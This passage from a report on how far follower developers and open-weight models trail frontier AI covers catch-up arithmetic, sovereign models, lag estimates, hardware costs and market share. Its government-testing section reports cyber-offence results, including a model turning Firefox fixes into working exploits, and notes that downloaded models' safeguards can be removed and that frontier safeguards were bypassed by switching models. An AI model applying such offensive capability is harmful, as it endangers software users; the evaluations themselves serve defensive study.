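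Cunningham and colleagues go too far in treating the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. They also did not test better data, and they stopped at 2023, before reasoning models. The Mertens study, which covers later years, found that methods mattered more for small models than for large ones. Both findings could be right if new architectures mainly help large developers while distillation and better data mainly help small ones.

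The bias may also partly reflect who was looking for new methods, since companies with big clusters want methods that work on big clusters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers who could not get more computing power might invent methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### When the gap in ability closes

A follower can fall further behind in years and still get closer in ability, if each additional year of progress adds less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made this argument with an extreme example. One developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Another starts with $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and better methods. A model's prediction error is

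error = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155),

where *C* is its training compute after adjusting for better methods, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing power can remove.

With these numbers, the richer developer pulls ahead at first, and the gap in error peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the poorer developer is nearly five years behind, but the gap in error has shrunk to 0.09 because both models are approaching the same floor. After 20 years the gap in error is about 0.01, though by then the richer developer would be spending over $100 trillion a year, close to the output of the whole world. It would have to stop raising its budget long before that, and the poorer developer would then stop falling further behind in years.

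A more serious weakness, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge, is that the argument applies only to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning and artificially generated data may let models acquire skills that the text does not contain, so there may be no common floor to approach. The evidence in 2025 was also mixed. Benchmark scores of cheap models had moved closer to those of the best models, but a comparison of small and large models was inconclusive.

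All three researchers revised the argument a year later, with two colleagues, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that whether latecomers catch up depends on how one measures ability. A bounded measure, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, has a ceiling. As long as the follower's computing power keeps growing through better chips and methods, both developers approach that ceiling and the gap eventually closes.

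For unbounded measures, which have no ceiling, Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), provided that it grows fairly smoothly. This condition is very demanding, because log(log *C*) rises by the same small amount each time computing power is squared, for example from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ and then to 10⁴⁰. If a measure grows faster, the leader has a lasting advantage, and on many measures the advantage keeps widening.

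Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI agents. The first has to check the agent's code every few hours and wants the work done between checks to be correct. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between the leader's agent and a cheaper one. The second wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. Tasks can always get longer, so this engineer will keep benefiting from better models.

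A calculation shows how the same two models can look almost equal to one engineer and very different to the other. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computing power. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, it takes about 90 times as much computing power to halve the error rate, so the follower makes about 1.4 times as many errors per step. If one error ruins the whole task, the longest task that each model has an even chance of finishing is as follows:

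| Leader's error rate per step | Follower's error rate | Leader's longest task | Follower's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 69 steps | 48 steps |
| 0.01% | 0.014% | About 6,900 steps | About 4,900 steps |

As both models improve, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.4 percentage points to 0.004, while the difference in the length of task they can finish grows from 21 steps to about 2,000. The follower can still finish tasks about 70 per cent as long as the leader can. That might be enough for routine maintenance but not for a project that needs 6,000 steps.

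The best chess programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human. Paying for the best program therefore makes sense for someone entering a computer chess tournament, but not for someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a tiny lead is worth having where the best performer takes the whole reward, as when a contract goes to the highest scorer. This helps explain why customers pay so much more for the newest AI models even though older ones can do many of the same jobs.

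The gap on a bounded measure can also widen for years before it closes. In one of Fogelson and colleagues' illustrations, a developer keeps its spending fixed from the release of GPT-4 in 2023, while the leader keeps spending more. With the constants they chose, the difference in their success rates on tasks that take a human four hours peaks at about 47 percentage points around 2028 and falls below one point by 2040. AI agents have improved faster than this illustration assumes, so the dates are only a rough guide, but a company that needs revenue in 2028 cannot wait for the gap to close.

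A newcomer with a modest budget would therefore do best in work where customers stop noticing improvements, such as transcribing calls or sorting documents. Microsoft similarly keeps its own models mainly for routine jobs.

### States that want their own models

Governments may value a weaker model that nobody else can switch off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

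Woodward and Rogoyski write that a determined state "can always build last year's model". The catch-up formula supports this only if the state keeps raising its spending. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each, while xAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000. If the chips were alike and one European developer had a whole gigafactory to itself, it would have about 18 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. With *g* at 3.5 and *r* at 3, it would be roughly nine months behind a developer with all of Colossus 2. If Europe then left the site unchanged, the lag would grow by about half a year every year. The nine-month estimate also assumes that the European team knows as much as the leaders do.

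Spending more does not necessarily make a state independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has produced its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. But it still depends on American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security's index of national AI projects, in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner and four fifths of those partners were American.

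States that only want to be sure of having a capable model have much cheaper options. By Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates, a government could run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. The government would also need to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on staff to test and operate the models.

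Last year's model may be adequate for translating official letters or answering questions about benefits, because performance on those tasks has a ceiling. Export controls are limited for the same reason. Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting a rival's computing power only delays its access to abilities with a ceiling, but can sustain a gap in abilities without one. Some dangerous abilities have a threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Falling costs will eventually put such abilities within reach of many developers, regardless of who develops them first.

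In cyber defence, an older model can sort security logs, review code and decide which faults to repair first. But a defender also has to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and the attacker may have a newer model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That delay hardly matters for sorting logs, but an attacker with the best closed model could have half a year to exploit flaws that a defender's open-weight model cannot find.

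## How far behind open-weight models are

A government or company can download a nearly up-to-date open-weight model without paying for a training run. By one careful estimate, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best closed model. Other tests show no gap, or a gap of eight months or more.

### Counting the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed to compare models from different years on one scale.

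| Model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the average lag at release. If a new best open-weight model came out every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would swing between two and six months and average four.

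The lag also depends on which release date one uses. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A customer willing to use Moonshot's servers waited only 52 days.

An open-weight model can match an older model's score and still trail the current best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled a version of GPT that was 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

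### Averages, eras and a forecast that failed

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average was four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Its rule favours open-weight models. It re-estimates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those estimates. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the 2026 average to six months, and that two-month difference is larger than the one-month increase between the two periods.

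Mozilla got a similar figure, 4.4 months, from METR's data on the longest software tasks that models can finish with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. For closed models, this length has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. For open-weight models, the length has doubled every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

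A forecast of this kind has already failed. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index since mid-2024. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this very seriously, and did the same for 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and indices. The average lag across them had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

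On 3 December the best open-weight model was still three months behind on Raschka's scale. Open-weight models had come closer on the Artificial Analysis index, which Dborin used. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of every closed model except Opus 5.5, which scored 58. But Artificial Analysis had probably switched to harder tests by then, as Fable 5 scored 60 in June and its successor only 53 in October.

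Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think it is a mistake to draw one line through all these years, because a benchmark no longer shows which model is ahead once they all score near the maximum. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. For the first era, they compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests such as school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. In every era, a closed developer leaps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

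The trend is based on only two halvings across three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also measured the time taken to match the first closed model of each era, and by then its maker may have released several better ones. So open-weight developers could be copying each new kind of model faster while staying about four months behind the leader. Mowshowitz estimates in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, and more likely six. He adds that more progress now happens each month, so the same lag may represent a larger gap than it used to.

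### Where the gap is small and where it is wide

The table shows some of the results Amazon published with Ergo, as percentages or scores out of 100. Amazon ran most of the tests itself.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
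| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (agents writing and running code) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| ProgramBench (writing programs) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's held-out software tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's held-out long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but scores little more than half as much on the science test. DeepSWE may no longer separate the best models well, since GPT-5.5, a generation older, still scores 69.2. On the science test, where the gaps are clearer, GPT-5.5 scores 6.3 and Opus 4.8 scores 9.0, so Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of the previous generation of closed models but well behind the current one.

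Amazon excluded its held-out tasks from Ergo's training data and considers them the fairest measure. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and its researchers probably had a good idea of what such work involves. That may be why Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on these tasks but loses to it on most public tests. This familiarity cannot explain why Opus 5.5 leads Ergo by 20 points on Amazon's own software tasks.

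Open-weight models generally lag further behind on private tests, which their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

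The gap is widest on long tasks. Fable 5.2 completes 72.6 per cent of Amazon's longest tasks and Ergo 20.5 per cent, as we would expect from Fogelson and colleagues' argument about measures without a ceiling. Open-weight models are also weak on very long documents. According to Mozilla, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent of the facts hidden in a million-token text, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro found 41 per cent. But Kimi K3 ranked first of all models at building web pages when it came out, in a vote by developers who didn't know which model had made which page.

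### What government testers found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), test open-weight models using some benchmarks that developers cannot see. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch AI estimated for the period.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. It also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a well-known public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by only 12 points, and on graduate-level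 science questions the two were level.

Government testers have studied hacking most closely, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. The two models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, but for most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. They were also much cheaper than closed models. On tasks that V4 Pro and the closed model Opus 4.5 always solved, V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

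In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all of it once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so with about 20 of them.

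An open-weight model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

### What a download contains

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A company can then run the model on its own machines, keep its data there, and train the model further on its own examples. AISI adds that the developer cannot change or withdraw the model later, which matters to governments after Anthropic had to switch off Mythos and Fable in June.

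Users of an open-weight model also decide what it may do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate a security breach involving OpenAI's models because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work.

Downloading an open-weight model does not provide what its developer would need to recreate it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none came with a full account of its training data. Developers do publish some of their methods, but a description of one improvement is far from enough to reproduce a model. Moonshot, for example, has described a new way of carrying information between a model's layers that reached the same performance with 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

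Z.ai's two latest models show how much open weights leave out. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that all the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and new artificial practice environments. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had a similar starting point to Z.ai's own researchers. But outsiders lacked the environments and the computing power and experience to use them, and nobody else made the same improvement first. A newcomer can build on open weights, but it depends on Z.ai or Moonshot for the next base model unless it can train one itself.

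### The hardware for a trillion parameters

A downloaded model also needs machines with enough memory to hold its weights:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers usually do much of their training with 16 bits per parameter. They can then round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits, though this may reduce the model's quality.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
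|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1.5 TB | 0.7 TB | 0.4 TB |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 1.1 TB | 0.6 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 6 TB | 3 TB | 1.5 TB |

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of accelerator memory, and one with eight of the newer B300s has about 2.3 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter barely fits on the H200 server, leaving little room for the working memory each conversation needs. Ergo at 8 bits would need the B300 server. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as "3T-class", would need two B300 servers at 8 bits or one at 4 bits.

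Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it fast but hardly reduces the memory it needs. The next token may use different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on rented H200s, B200s and B300s, and checked that it could still reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

An eight-chip server costs around $400,000 to buy, or about $350,000 a year to rent at $5 per GPU-hour. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a year's rent would buy 35 billion output tokens, or nearly 100 million a day. A company that needs far fewer would save money by using Moonshot's service, unless it has to keep its data in-house. Including charges for input tokens would lower the break-even point, and including the cost of engineers to run the server would raise it.

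Smaller models need less equipment but are further behind. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

Most customers can leave the hardware to a hosting company. Fireworks, which mainly serves open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open weights let a company with chips but no research team sell a model only months behind the best, but they don't make the infrastructure easier to replicate.

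### What could widen or close the gap

Published lags don't count the time developers use models privately before release. OpenAI's staff used Astra before its release, and Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier in private. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for two months before its release, the true lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release would have been about four months instead of two. Open-weight developers also have models before the public does, but apparently not for as long. Moonshot published its model's weights 12 days after it started selling access, and Z.ai planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model's safety.

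The gap would widen immediately if the best open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights. Alibaba already sells its largest Qwen models only as a service, according to Epoch AI's data, and Meta did the same with the first Muse Spark before it released an open version. A developer that publishes its weights has to compete with every hosting company that runs them. So far this has not deterred investors. Z.ai had only $105 million of revenue in 2025, but its stock-market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Amazon has its own reason to publish, since it can earn money by renting out the machines on which customers run Ergo.

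If American developers managed to stop distillation, the gap might also widen, though nobody knows by how much.

Governments could also restrict open weights. In August Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models, and by September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models does not cover open ones. A ban would work only on future models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. American law could also stop American companies from using Chinese models more easily than it could stop Moonshot from publishing them.

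Developers may choose to hold back some abilities. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If other developers do the same, open-weight models could fall further behind in hacking while they catch up in ordinary programming.

### More of the usage than of the money

Open-weight models have taken a large share of usage from closed ones, at least among customers who can switch easily. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in requests for 51 weeks.

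Open-weight models have taken a much smaller share of revenue than of usage. By Nicolas's figures, closed models still earn nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, and Anthropic and OpenAI dominate corporate spending. Cheap tokens also attract work that nobody would pay a closed developer to do, so some of the open models' usage is new business, not revenue taken from closed developers.

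Competition from open models probably limits what closed developers can charge for all but their best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as Willison notes. The best open-weight model therefore no longer costs less than every closed one. DeepSeek more than doubled its output price in August, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price.

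A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests that quality is not the main obstacle to using open models. Of those surveyed, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about their difficulties with open models, 27 per cent named infrastructure and computing costs, and 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.
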